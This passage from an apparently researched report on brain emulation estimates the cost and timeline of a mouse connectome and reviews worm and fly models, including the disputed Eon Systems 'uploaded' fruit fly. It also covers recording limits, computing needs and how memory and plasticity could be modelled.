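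PATHFINDER reduces the labour about 28-fold from the 100,000 person-years given on Wellcome's website, compared with 84-fold from the 300,000 that Rieger and colleagues use. They take their figure from the same Wellcome report and describe it as the lower estimate. Either way, about 3,580 person-years of work would remain, which would take a staff of 1,000 about three and a half years.

Even this may be optimistic. Rieger and colleagues estimate that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of wiring, which at PATHFINDER's error rate means millions of mistakes. At 67,200 cubic microns an hour, a person would need about 14,900 hours to correct that volume. If it contained only two million mistakes, the proofreader would have to fix one every 27 seconds. This seems feasible for an obvious break in an axon, but quick for a place where two axons touch and the image is unclear.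 The test also covered only one part of the cortex, and the same rate might not hold in the cerebellum or in the dense bundles of axons that run between regions.

Finishing the proofreading of the MICrONS volume would give a much better estimate for the whole brain. At PATHFINDER's rate, seven people could proofread a block of that size in about a year, though the MICrONS images came from a different kind of electron microscope and might need more correction.

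Software continues to improve. Rieger and colleagues trained a generative model, MoGen, to produce artificial pieces of neuron, then added them to PATHFINDER's training data. This reduced errors by 4.4 percent, to about 0.76 per millimetre, which they estimate would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) found that, on fruit fly data, a model trained on past corrections could deliver 90 percent of the benefit of one proofreading workflow for 20 percent of the effort. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) released 716,485 expert proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data, which anyone can use to train software that corrects both splits and merges. The paper still describes proofreading as the "rate-limiting step".

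### Swelling the tissue and labelling the neurons

PATHFINDER helps people correct electron microscope images. Expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue in a gel, could replace the electron microscope. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish details closer than about 200 nanometres apart. If the tissue swells to 20 times its length, the same microscope can distinguish details that were originally 10 nanometres apart.

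The drawback is that swelling a mouse brain 20-fold in every direction multiplies its volume by 8,000, turning half a millilitre of brain into four litres of gel. Payne argues that expansion with light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, can match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost.

For years, expansion microscopy could not produce images good enough to trace every neuron in a piece of mammalian brain. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues produced such images in 2025 with a method called LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), which combines a specially designed gel with automated tracing to follow neurons down to individual synapses. The method also shows where particular molecules are. Researchers have so far used LICONN only on small pieces of tissue, so it is not yet known how well it would work across a whole brain.

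E11 Bio wants to make neurons easier to tell apart before software traces them. Its method, PRISM, uses harmless viruses to deliver genes for a set of small protein tags. Each neuron makes a random combination of the tags, which serves as its barcode. Researchers expand the tissue, wash it with fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular tags, and photograph it, then repeat the washing and photographing with other antibodies. If two fragments on either side of a gap have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron.

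E11 Bio has shown 18 tags, which allow 2¹⁸ or 262,144 combinations. That is far fewer than the mouse's 70 million neurons, but the software usually has to choose only among the few axons near a gap. A more serious limit is how often each tag appears. If every neuron makes each of *k* tags with probability *p*, the chance that two neurons have the same barcode is

$$\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right)^k$$

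If each of 18 tags independently appears in half of neurons, the chance that two neurons share a barcode is 1 in 262,144. If each tag appears in only a fifth of neurons, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. Neurons that the virus misses have no barcode, and a faint tag can be misread. Payne expects to scale up to millions or billions of combinations. Balwit, who visited the company, reports that nobody yet knows how much labour the barcodes will save.

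Ding and Zhao's software, SkNeXt, offers another way to trace neurons in light microscope images. It first traces each neuron as a thin skeleton in a reduced copy of the images. People correct the skeletons, and the software then loads the full-resolution images only where a skeleton passes. On mouse data sets of up to 2 petabytes, the last step took 3 to 14 days on a single graphics processor. Much of its speed comes from skipping empty regions, but a scan that showed every neuron would have very few. Correcting the skeletons took people about half an hour per neuron. At that rate, 70 million neurons would take 35 million hours, almost five times the estimate for PATHFINDER.

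### Is $100 million realistic?

Schons writes that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER have opened a path to a full mouse brain map in about five years for $100 million. Balwit reports the same cost and timeline as E11 Bio's target. Schons consulted Payne, so both figures may well come from the same estimate.

Applying the claimed savings to the 2023 estimates gives a rough check. The proofreading figures below are the Wellcome range divided by 84. The other savings are the ones Payne claims, which cut the cost of imaging to a tenth and the cost of tracing to between a tenth and a hundredth.

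| Step | Electron microscopy, 2023 estimate | With the claimed savings |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $20–30 million |
| Alignment and tracing | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $83–250 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $111–360 million |

Even if every projected saving is achieved, the total is slightly above $100 million at the low end and several times higher at the high end. It excludes storage and the cost of developing the methods. It also assumes that PATHFINDER would save as much labour on light microscope images as it did on the electron microscope images in its test. Barcodes could reduce the proofreading cost further, but nobody has measured by how much for a large volume. In his budget for an emulation, Schons allows a few hundred million dollars for a first mouse connectome, which fits the table better.

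According to Schons, the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm in the 1980s to about $100 for recent work on small animals. But a mouse would still have to cost much less per neuron than a fly. A budget of $300 million for the whole process would allow about $4 per neuron, which at $20 an hour would pay for about 13 minutes of proofreading and nothing else. At PATHFINDER's rate, proofreading would take about six minutes per neuron, so the budget is feasible in theory, but only if nearly all the other steps become cheap as well.

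### When could the map be finished?

The earliest date comes from Payne, who predicted in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could be completed within five years, by the end of 2029. E11 Bio planned to increase both the number of barcodes and the volume it images about tenfold each year. Five years of that growth would multiply the volume by 100,000, enough to go from 0.005 cubic millimetres to a whole mouse brain. At threefold a year, the same increase would take more than ten years. Counting Schons's five years from 2026 gives 2031.

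Public programmes have slower schedules. The US National Institutes of Health launched BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023, and the Allen Institute leads one of its centres. According to Schons, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain, or about 17 cubic millimetres, by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. Proofreading the 2028 portion would take about 120 person-years at PATHFINDER's rate, nearly four times the work that went into the fly. If the infrastructure is ready in 2033 and imaging then takes five years, the scan would be complete around 2038. In 2023, Wellcome recommended making a mouse connectome a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, which would mean between 2033 and 2038.

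The volumes now being mapped are still small compared with a whole brain. BRAIN CONNECTS includes work on pieces of about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 percent of a mouse brain. In April 2026, Januszewski and Rieger wrote in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that Google had "recently launched an effort to map a small section of mouse brain". The Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome Part 2* (2021) reported that John Ngai, the director of the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, expected it to be at least five years before anyone could start on a whole mouse brain. A project that began electron microscopy at the end of 2026 with 20 microscopes would finish imaging at the end of 2031, even if proofreading took no time.

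Experts disagree mainly about how soon proofreading will stop limiting the pace of mapping. Schons says many in the field think they are on track to solve this problem soon. Thomas Macrina, who worked on MICrONS and founded the brain-mapping company Zetta AI, told Princeton University (2025) that the methods had become much faster and more efficient over the last several years. Januszewski and Rieger, who helped develop the software behind much of this optimism, are more cautious. They wrote that reconstructing entire mammalian brains "remains far out of reach" and that human checking is still the slowest step. On present evidence, 2029 to 2031 is possible only if barcodes or better software remove most of the remaining labour and somebody pays for the whole brain almost immediately. The mid-to-late 2030s looks more likely, close to Wellcome's recommended goal of 2033 to 2038.

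## Why has a wiring map not yet produced a faithful emulation?

Researchers have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has turned it into a model that reproduces the worm's full behaviour. The map lists about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, and 600 gap junctions, pores that let electric current pass directly between cells. Modellers mainly lack measurements of how the mapped neurons behave. Computing power is sufficient, since an ordinary home computer can simulate the worm's roughly 300 neurons.

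### What the worm's map leaves out

The worm's map doesn't directly show how strong each synapse is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. In 2019, Cook and colleagues estimated the strengths indirectly by counting how many slices of tissue each synapse spanned. To measure them directly, an experimenter has to cut through the tough outer layer of an immobilized worm and attach a glass electrode to one or a few cells. Such recordings exist for only a small share of the worm's neurons and ion channels, so modellers fill many of the gaps with values from other species.

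The map also omits signals that travel outside synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can affect cells with no direct connection to the sender, and no worm model yet includes them. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons while filming the rest of the worm's head, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring because some of them travelled outside synapses.

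Recordings of the worm's neural activity are short and incomplete. One of the largest data sets covers about 150 head neurons, half the worm's total, in around 60 freely moving worms. Each recording lasted 16 minutes and captured fewer than two images a second. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks that could predict the neurons' activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, based on how quickly the predictions improved with more data.

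One of the most complete worm models is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It has multi-compartment models of 136 neurons, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and a virtual body with 96 muscles. The neurons respond to the body's surroundings and control its movement. The virtual worm can crawl in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical.

Zhao and colleagues checked five of their neuron models against electrode recordings and set the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. An optimization program then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings from real worms. The program was not constrained by what is known about each neuron's neurotransmitter, so some synapses may excite a cell that they inhibit in the animal. The correlations between pairs of neurons matched the recorded ones with a mean squared error of 0.076, so a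 typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be, because the program adjusted the synapses to produce it.

BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and nearly all of its behaviour, including sleeping, searching for mates and learning which smells come with food.

The lack of a worm emulation after 40 years could mean that wiring does not predict function well, or only that nobody has collected the other data needed. Zanichelli and colleagues favour the second explanation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to rely on data that laboratories had gathered for other purposes, and few large recordings of worm neurons existed at the time. The worm may also be unusually difficult to emulate for its size, because few of its neurons produce spikes and it depends heavily on signals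 outside synapses. Its history is therefore good evidence that a wiring map alone is not enough, but it gives little reason to expect a mouse emulation to fail.

### The limits of recording

An ideal recording would capture every spike of every neuron for days while the animal moved freely. Existing methods achieve some of this by giving up the rest. Many microscopes scan a laser from point to point, so covering more neurons leaves less time for each one and makes the measurements noisier or less frequent. Voltage imaging, which uses molecules that glow according to a neuron's voltage, is fast enough to catch single spikes. But the glow is faint, and the bright light it requires damages cells, so sessions usually last only minutes. Most recordings that cover many neurons also require holding the animal's head still, which prevents much of its natural behaviour.

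To compare methods, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons by the number of samples per neuron per second, up to a ceiling of 200. A complete recording of *N* neurons at that ceiling needs

$$R = 200N$$

samples a second. This comes to 60,000 for the worm, 20 million for a larval zebrafish, 28 million for a fruit fly and 14 billion for a mouse.

| Recording | Neurons | Samples per neuron per second | Share of the required rate | Animal |
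|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium imaging | 150 | 1.7 | 1/240 | Moving freely |
| Zebrafish, calcium imaging | 70,000 | 1 | 1/290 | Head held still |
| Zebrafish, voltage imaging | 25,000 to 33,000 | 200 | 1/4 to 1/3 | Head held still |
| Mouse, calcium imaging | 1 million | 2 | 1/7,000 | Head held still |
| Mouse, microscope worn on the head | 1,000 | Up to 40 | 1/350,000 at best | Moving freely |

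The worm's figure understates the quality of its recordings, because neurons that don't spike change more slowly and need fewer samples. The zebrafish voltage recording is closest to the target, but it comes from a single fish. In mice, voltage imaging has reached only about 300 neurons, for a little over 20 minutes.

Fruit fly brains are harder to image than fish brains because they contain air-filled breathing tubes that scatter light. After removing the tubes, one team imaged a whole fly brain 28 times a second, but each point in the images was about 10 micrometres deep. Most of the neurons' cell bodies are only 2 to 6 micrometres across, so the images could not separate them all.

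Getting signals out of a mouse brain is harder than storing them. A complete recording would produce about 100 terabytes an hour at two bytes per sample, which a large data centre could handle. But light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can distinguish individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, in a brain roughly a centimetre long. Electrodes reach deeper, but each detects only the cells around it.

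Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has increased about 100-fold since 2008, which means it has doubled roughly every two and a half years. At that pace, the 7,000-fold increase needed for a mouse would take another 33 years, until the late 2050s. This is probably optimistic, because much of the past growth came from optical methods, which can't reach most of the mouse's brain.

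### Why passive recordings are not enough

Even a complete recording might not be enough to determine how the neurons affect each other. Suppose that neuron C adds up the activity of neurons A and B, with a separate strength *w* for each connection:

$$c = w_A a + w_B b$$

If A and B are always equally active, a recording reveals only the sum of the strengths of their connections to C. Strengths of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 3 and −1 would all fit the data perfectly, although in the last case B inhibits C. A longer recording would help only if it included moments when A and B differed in activity. If a modeller chose the wrong strengths, the model might seem accurate until such a moment was simulated.

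An experimenter can resolve this by perturbing the circuit, for example by silencing B with optogenetics. Any remaining activity in C must then come from A, so the experimenter can measure *w*<sub>A</sub> directly.

A brain model that fits one kind of recording can still be wrong. In 2020, the Allen Institute released a model of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 230,000 neurons tuned to match spikes recorded from living mice. In a 2023 study, researchers compared the model with a different measurement, the flow of electric current through the layers of the cortex, and found that it didn't match. To correct it, they had to change connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

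Perturbing neurons can also provide useful information when only behaviour is recorded. Cowley and colleagues silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male fruit flies, one type at a time, and recorded the courtship of 459 pairs of flies. They trained a neural network on the males' movements and songs, switching off the matching unit for each silenced type. The training used no neural recordings, but the network's activity had a correlation of 0.35 with the responses of real neurons. That is far from accurate, but the training data were comparatively easy to collect.

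The number of pairs of sending and receiving neurons to test grows with the square of the number of neurons. A worm has about 90,000 pairs, and Randi and colleagues tested about a quarter of them. A 2023 proposal to work out what every worm neuron does would take thousands of hours of experiments. A fruit fly has about 20 billion pairs, but only about 0.01 percent of them, or about 2 million, share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues suggest testing only those. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them hardly affect each other, which was often untrue in the worm.

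### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly offers the best evidence so far that wiring can predict function. In the 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues, every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same electrical properties. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

$$w_{ij} = W s_j n_{ij}$$

where *n*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses between them and *s*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if neuron *j* excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had already predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter, which gave the sign. The only number left to adjust was *W*, which is the same for more than 50 million synapses.

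Shiu and colleagues set *W* using one known behaviour. They chose a value that made a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate when the model's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to tastes or to movements of the antennae, and which ones the fly needed for feeding and grooming. They compared these predictions with recordings from real flies and with experiments that activated or silenced the same neurons. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct. The model also predicted that one little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

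This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the tests concentrated on feeding and grooming, which researchers had already studied in detail. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the correct answer was "no effect". If that were the answer in 80 percent of the tests, a model that always predicted no effect would score 80 percent.

The model's neurons are silent unless the experimenter activates some of them. In a living fly, many neurons fire spontaneously, and other neurons can send information by making them pause. The model can't reproduce this, since inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, write that nobody has simulated a whole fly brain with its natural background activity. The model also has no gap junctions or plasticity, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited other cells.

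### Eon Systems' "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that aims to emulate human brains, connected this model to a virtual body. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. On 8 March, chief executive Michael Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). The posts received millions of views.

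Andregg wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" with only four things: the wiring, the number of synapses in each connection, a list of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and the leaky integrate-and-fire model. He did not say what the 91 percent measured. Shiu and colleagues reported the same score for their 164 predictions, and their tests involved no virtual body, so the figure probably describes the 2024 brain model and not the behaviour of the fly in the video.

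Eon did mention some limitations in its announcement. The simulated fly could not form long-term memories because the model has no plasticity. Eon also could not trace the neurons that control the muscles, because the map covered only the brain. Instead, the company connected brain signals that accompany particular movements to the controls of NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argued that this connection produced most of the fly's behavior. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, said that the body already contained programs for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on. With such a body, even random signals could produce movements that look like a fly's. The virtual world was also very simple. The fly groomed when dust built up and followed a smell to the food when it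 detected one. There may have been only one sensible action at each moment, so the video can't show whether the brain model was choosing between actions.

Carboncopies also pointed out that the video combined two brain models. Shiu's model controlled the body, while the glowing neural activity shown beside the fly came from a separate model of the fly visual system. Its developers built that second model from a typical circuit, rather than copying a particular fly, and trained it on a visual task.

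Eon answered the early questions with a technical explanation on its website. Carboncopies accepted Eon's argument that it is worth testing how much behaviour comes from wiring alone, and called the demonstration "a clever integration of preceding work". But it concluded that nobody had validated the brain model by showing that its internal activity matched a fly's.

According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had published the code for the brain, which came from the 2024 paper, but not the new code that linked it to the body, so outsiders could not check the most important part. The blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* claims that its writer took about three days to reproduce part of a demonstration that appears to be Eon's. This suggests that combining the existing pieces was not the hardest part of the problem, but it does not verify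 Eon's version.

The Decoder also reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain with 70 million neurons within two years, or by March 2028. The most optimistic forecast for a complete mouse connectome, Payne's, is the end of 2029. Eon would therefore have to guess most of the wiring, and the result could not meet the minimum definition of an emulation, which requires an accurate connectome. Eon could still run a simulation of that size by then, since other groups have already simulated far more neurons.

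### A fly's nervous system plays video games

A 2026 map removes one of the limitations Andregg described. In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) introduced the first complete map of a male fly's central nervous system. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Modellers can now follow a signal from the eyes through the brain to the neurons that move the muscles.

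Within days, hobbyists were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* describes how Alex Wormuth connected it to the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame of the game stimulated the model's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operated the controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine cells, as a punishment the model might learn from. Jessica Paquette used the map to play *Super Mario 64*, and Mario jumped around and repeatedly ran into walls. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* reports that others built versions for *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

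These projects show that the data are easy to use and that a network with the fly's wiring can run fast enough to control a game, but they reveal very little about flies. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most had no working loop from the senses to movement. The *Beat Saber* player had trained on a single song, could not play others and made little use of its visual input. Mineault wrote that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which trained a flexible program to translate the network's activity into moves or changed the network itself during training.

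To test whether the wiring matters, a developer could replace the fly's connectome with a randomly wired network of the same size, repeat the training and compare the scores. If the random network played equally well, the skill must have come from the trained program.

### No agreed test of success

The disagreement over Eon's fly was mainly about what counts as success, and the three verdicts can all be correct under their own definitions. Andregg counted a brain model that produced several behaviours as an uploaded animal. Carboncopies also requires a model to reproduce internal activity, and says an "upload" must contain the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual. Under the older of the two minimum definitions from Zanichelli and colleagues, the same brain model might qualify as an emulation even if it is inaccurate.

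Zanichelli and colleagues and Carboncopies say that the field has no agreed standard for a faithful emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that combine predictions of neural activity, responses to perturbation and behaviour in a body. Carboncopies suggests checking whether a digital fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing, works as it does in a real fly. It also wants to compare neural activity when the animal is not performing a task, since a model could succeed at a task by a completely different method from the animal's.

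None of these proposals specifies how close the match has to be. Two real flies don't have identical activity, so requiring a generic emulation to match one fly spike for spike would make little sense. A fairer standard might be that the emulation differs from a real fly no more than real flies differ from each other. To apply this standard, researchers would need recordings of many flies in the same situations and have to decide which differences matter.

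This affects forecasts. If Eon announces a mouse emulation in 2028, the company and its critics could disagree about whether Eon has met its target, even if they agree on what the model can do.

### Predicting function from structure

Nobody can record most of a mouse's brain, so researchers building a mouse emulation would have to infer how its neurons function from their structure. To learn how to do this, they would record and perturb the neurons of a small animal and then map the same brain, ideally with labels for important molecules. If the resulting predictions held for other animals of the same species, researchers could try the method on a small piece of mouse brain, and eventually on a whole mouse connectome.

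The strongest evidence that this could work comes from the fly's visual system. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of about 45,000 neurons by repeating a detailed map of a small region, since the fly's visual system consists of many similar columns. They knew the wiring and had estimates of which synapses excite or inhibit, but they didn't know the strengths of the synapses or the electrical properties of the cells. To find these, they trained the model to detect motion in film clips, without using recordings of neurons. After training, the model's neurons had several properties that experimenters had already measured in living flies. Some responded to light turning on and others to light turning off, and two well-known types responded to movement in particular directions.

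*Simulating the brain and body of the fruit fly*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk about this work, describes "highly accurate predictions" of activity from only the connectivity of a dead brain. It omits that the researchers also used their knowledge of what the circuit was for. Detecting motion is an obvious task for part of a fly's visual system, but nobody could specify the right task for most of a mouse's brain with similar confidence. The wiring still mattered, because the model did much worse when the researchers altered the connections or their signs.

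A smaller zebrafish study gives some reason to think that a map of one animal can predict activity in others. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one fish, in circuits that control eye position. They built a very simple model with connection strengths based on synapse counts and compared it with recordings from 20 other fish. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. This is encouraging for a generic emulation, although the study tested only one small, well-understood circuit.

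According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, neuroscientists still disagree about how much structure reveals about function. Both successes came from brains whose wiring is similar from one animal to the next. Mineault notes that wiring largely determines what a circuit does in flies, while much of the function in the mammalian cortex comes from learning. If so, a method that works in flies might fail in mice, because small differences in synaptic strength produced by experience could matter much more.

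Zebrafish should soon provide a harder test. ZAPBench, a public data set and benchmark by Lueckmann and colleagues, contains two hours of activity from about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, recorded about once a second while the fish responded to nine kinds of visual scene. Developers train models on part of the recording and try to predict the rest, including activity during one kind of scene left out of training. The same team is mapping the wiring of that fish's brain. Once the map is available, researchers can compare models with and without the wiring data on the same neurons.

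The first results without the wiring were modest. One model that worked directly from the video predicted the next moment fairly well but became less accurate further ahead, especially for the unfamiliar scene. Training it on two other fish first did not help. If adding the wiring improves predictions mainly for the unfamiliar scene, that would suggest the map contains information about how the brain works that two hours of activity do not.

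In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the fish's connectome in about a year. A year later, Januszewski and Jain of Google Research still described their efforts to map whole vertebrate brains as ongoing, so the fish map was probably unfinished. Even with a finished map, ZAPBench cannot show how well structure predicts individual spikes, because its rate of one image a second is far too slow to capture them. The benchmark also includes no systematic perturbations, so a model could predict the activity correctly with the wrong connection strengths.

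The MICrONS data include both wiring and activity for the same cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, so researchers can start testing whether rules they learn from fish or flies work in mammals before a whole mouse connectome exists. If mapping a mouse brain takes until the mid-to-late 2030s, they have about a decade to make structure-to-function inference work before the lack of it delays a mouse emulation.

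## How much biological detail and computing power would be enough?

Nobody knows how much of a neuron's biology a model has to include before it behaves like the animal. The level of detail required determines both what a laboratory has to scan and how large a computer the model needs. If the receptors at a synapse affect behaviour, for example, the scan has to show them and the program has to track them.

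In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom put the computing needed for a human brain anywhere between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second. The lower figure is about the peak speed of one modern graphics processor (GPU). The upper figure is more than 500 billion times the measured speed of El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak hardware speeds have tripled about every two years. At that pace, the time needed to get from the lower figure to the upper one would be

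$$t = 2 \times \frac{\ln 10^{15}}{\ln 3} \approx 63 \text{ years}$$

A forecaster who looked only at computing power could therefore move the predicted date of a human brain emulation by six decades by choosing a different level of biological detail.

### From point neurons to molecules

| Model of a neuron | What it includes | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage and a threshold | 4,000 to 40,000 |
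| Hodgkin–Huxley | The ion channels that produce a spike | A few hundred thousand to over a million |
| Multi-compartment, five sections | Ion channels and a simple dendrite | Up to about 4 million |
| Molecular dynamics | Every atom | Not feasible for even one neuron |

The computing estimates come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The best evidence that point neurons are detailed enough is the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, which used identical leaky integrate-and-fire cells and made mostly correct predictions about feeding and grooming. But those behaviours may depend less on the details of each cell than learning does, and the test can't be repeated in a mammal without a complete mammalian connectome, which doesn't exist yet.

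Multi-compartment models can reproduce the local spikes that sometimes occur in a dendrite branch when several inputs arrive together. Some of these models divide a cell into thousands of sections, but two to five may be enough in many situations.

More detailed models also have more parameters to measure. Schons writes that a single model neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters, which would come to 3.5 trillion for a mouse. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, faced this problem when it modelled part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million multi-compartment neurons. The researchers tuned the ion channels to match laboratory recordings. They had no connectome, so a program placed synapses where the branches of neighbouring cells came close together, then removed enough to match measured densities.

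The rat cortex model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living brain. But many combinations of parameters can produce similar activity, so the resemblance did not show that the model worked the way a rat's cortex does. A simple model with measured wiring may be closer to an emulation than a detailed model with guessed wiring.

The evidence for including neuromodulators is stronger. Mutant worms that lack a particular neuropeptide often behave abnormally, and neuropeptides help control feeding, aggression and sleep in flies. Researchers have identified 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors in the worm. These signals usually act slowly, but at least one can trigger a response within seconds. Modelling them might require little extra computing, since a program could track the concentration of each chemical in each region instead of at every synapse. The difficulty is finding out which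 cells release each chemical and which have receptors for it.

It is much less clear whether an emulation needs glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. When researchers reactivated a fear memory in mice, neurons and a type of glia called astrocytes changed their activity together. That suggests astrocytes may be involved in the memory, but they could be responding to the neurons without affecting what the mouse does. Zanichelli and colleagues list glia among the features whose importance is poorly understood and leave them out of their computing estimates.

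Simulating every molecule is impractical. Molecular dynamics programs, which track individual atoms, typically cover a few billionths of a second and at best a few millionths, whereas an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Researchers can still use these programs to help work out how a channel behaves, then include the result in a simpler model.

An emulation might also need data on which molecules are present at each synapse, even if it doesn't simulate them individually. Researchers have made more than 20 proteins visible in one piece of mouse brain by staining and imaging it in repeated rounds. Schons warns that hundreds of molecular labels might be necessary. If each round used four labels, 200 labels would take 50 rounds. At $20 million to $30 million per round, the most optimistic estimate for imaging a mouse brain once, this would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Lower-resolution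 rounds would be cheaper.

Some of these labels may be unnecessary. In 2021, Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger, so a modeller could estimate strength from an ordinary connectome. However, the study used one kind of measurement in one part of the cortex, and a synapse's size may not show how it changes with use.

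### Where do neuroscientists think memories are stored?

An emulation of a particular animal has to capture whatever stores its memories. In a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular or subcellular details. If they are right, a good connectome should contain most of the information needed to reproduce the animal's memories.

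But the respondents did not agree on the critical scale, the level of detail a brain scan would need. A majority thought a scan could ignore the positions of atoms within molecules, and most thought it would need to capture structures about 500 nanometres across. A majority also said it would need to capture the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. This seems to conflict with the 70.5 percent, but both answers could be correct if memories consist of synaptic strengths and a scan can determine those strengths only from the molecules.

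There is good evidence that memories do not depend on continuous electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brain activity stops, and the patients still have their long-term memories when they recover. But cold can make dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, disappear from hippocampal neurons. The spines return in the same places when the cells warm up, so something other than the spines must preserve their locations. A scan of a cold brain could miss the spines even though the animal would have kept its memories.

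Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked whether an emulation that reproduces an animal's long-term memory behaviour could in theory be built from its brain, assuming excellent preservation. The median probability was 40 percent if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 percent if they had also recorded the animal's own neurons before it died. The 40 percent figure is more relevant for a mouse, because nobody can record most of its neurons.

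Neuroscientists may disagree more deeply than the median suggests. On the easier question of whether at least some memories could be decoded from a preserved brain, the median was 41 percent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. People who answered high on one question tended to answer high on the other. Most neuroscientists may therefore be either fairly confident or very doubtful, with relatively few close to 40 percent.

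### Frozen synapses and learning

A generic emulation must be able to form new memories, though it doesn't need those of any particular animal. A model whose synapses couldn't change could still respond to its surroundings and briefly hold information in the activity circulating among its neurons. But it would be no better at finding its way out of an unfamiliar virtual maze on the tenth attempt than on the first.

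Modellers can already reproduce some of the changes that last for seconds or less. A synapse that has been very active may have less neurotransmitter available, for example, and then recover. The Tsodyks–Markram model represents this as a pool of resources that shrinks with use and refills over time. Learning depends on longer-lasting changes, for which a common model is spike-timing-dependent plasticity:

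$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+ e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_- e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here Δ*w* is the change in the synapse's strength, and Δ*t* is the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's. The synapse strengthens if the sender fires first and weakens if it fires second. *A*₊ and *A*₋ set the largest possible changes, and the two *τ* values, usually tens of milliseconds, set how close together the spikes have to be to have much effect.

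This formula cannot explain how synapses respond to bursts of spikes or to different firing rates. More elaborate versions include the combined effects of several spikes or track the calcium entering the synapse. Even these may not work in a living animal, because researchers usually base them on experiments that stimulate brain slices in artificial patterns.

A small error in such a rule can grow over time. Suppose a model strengthens its synapses by 1 percent too much every hour. Nobody would notice this in a five-minute test, but the synapses would be 27 percent too strong after a day and more than five times as strong as they should be after a week. Real brains have other processes that keep activity within limits, so the modeller would have to get those right as well.

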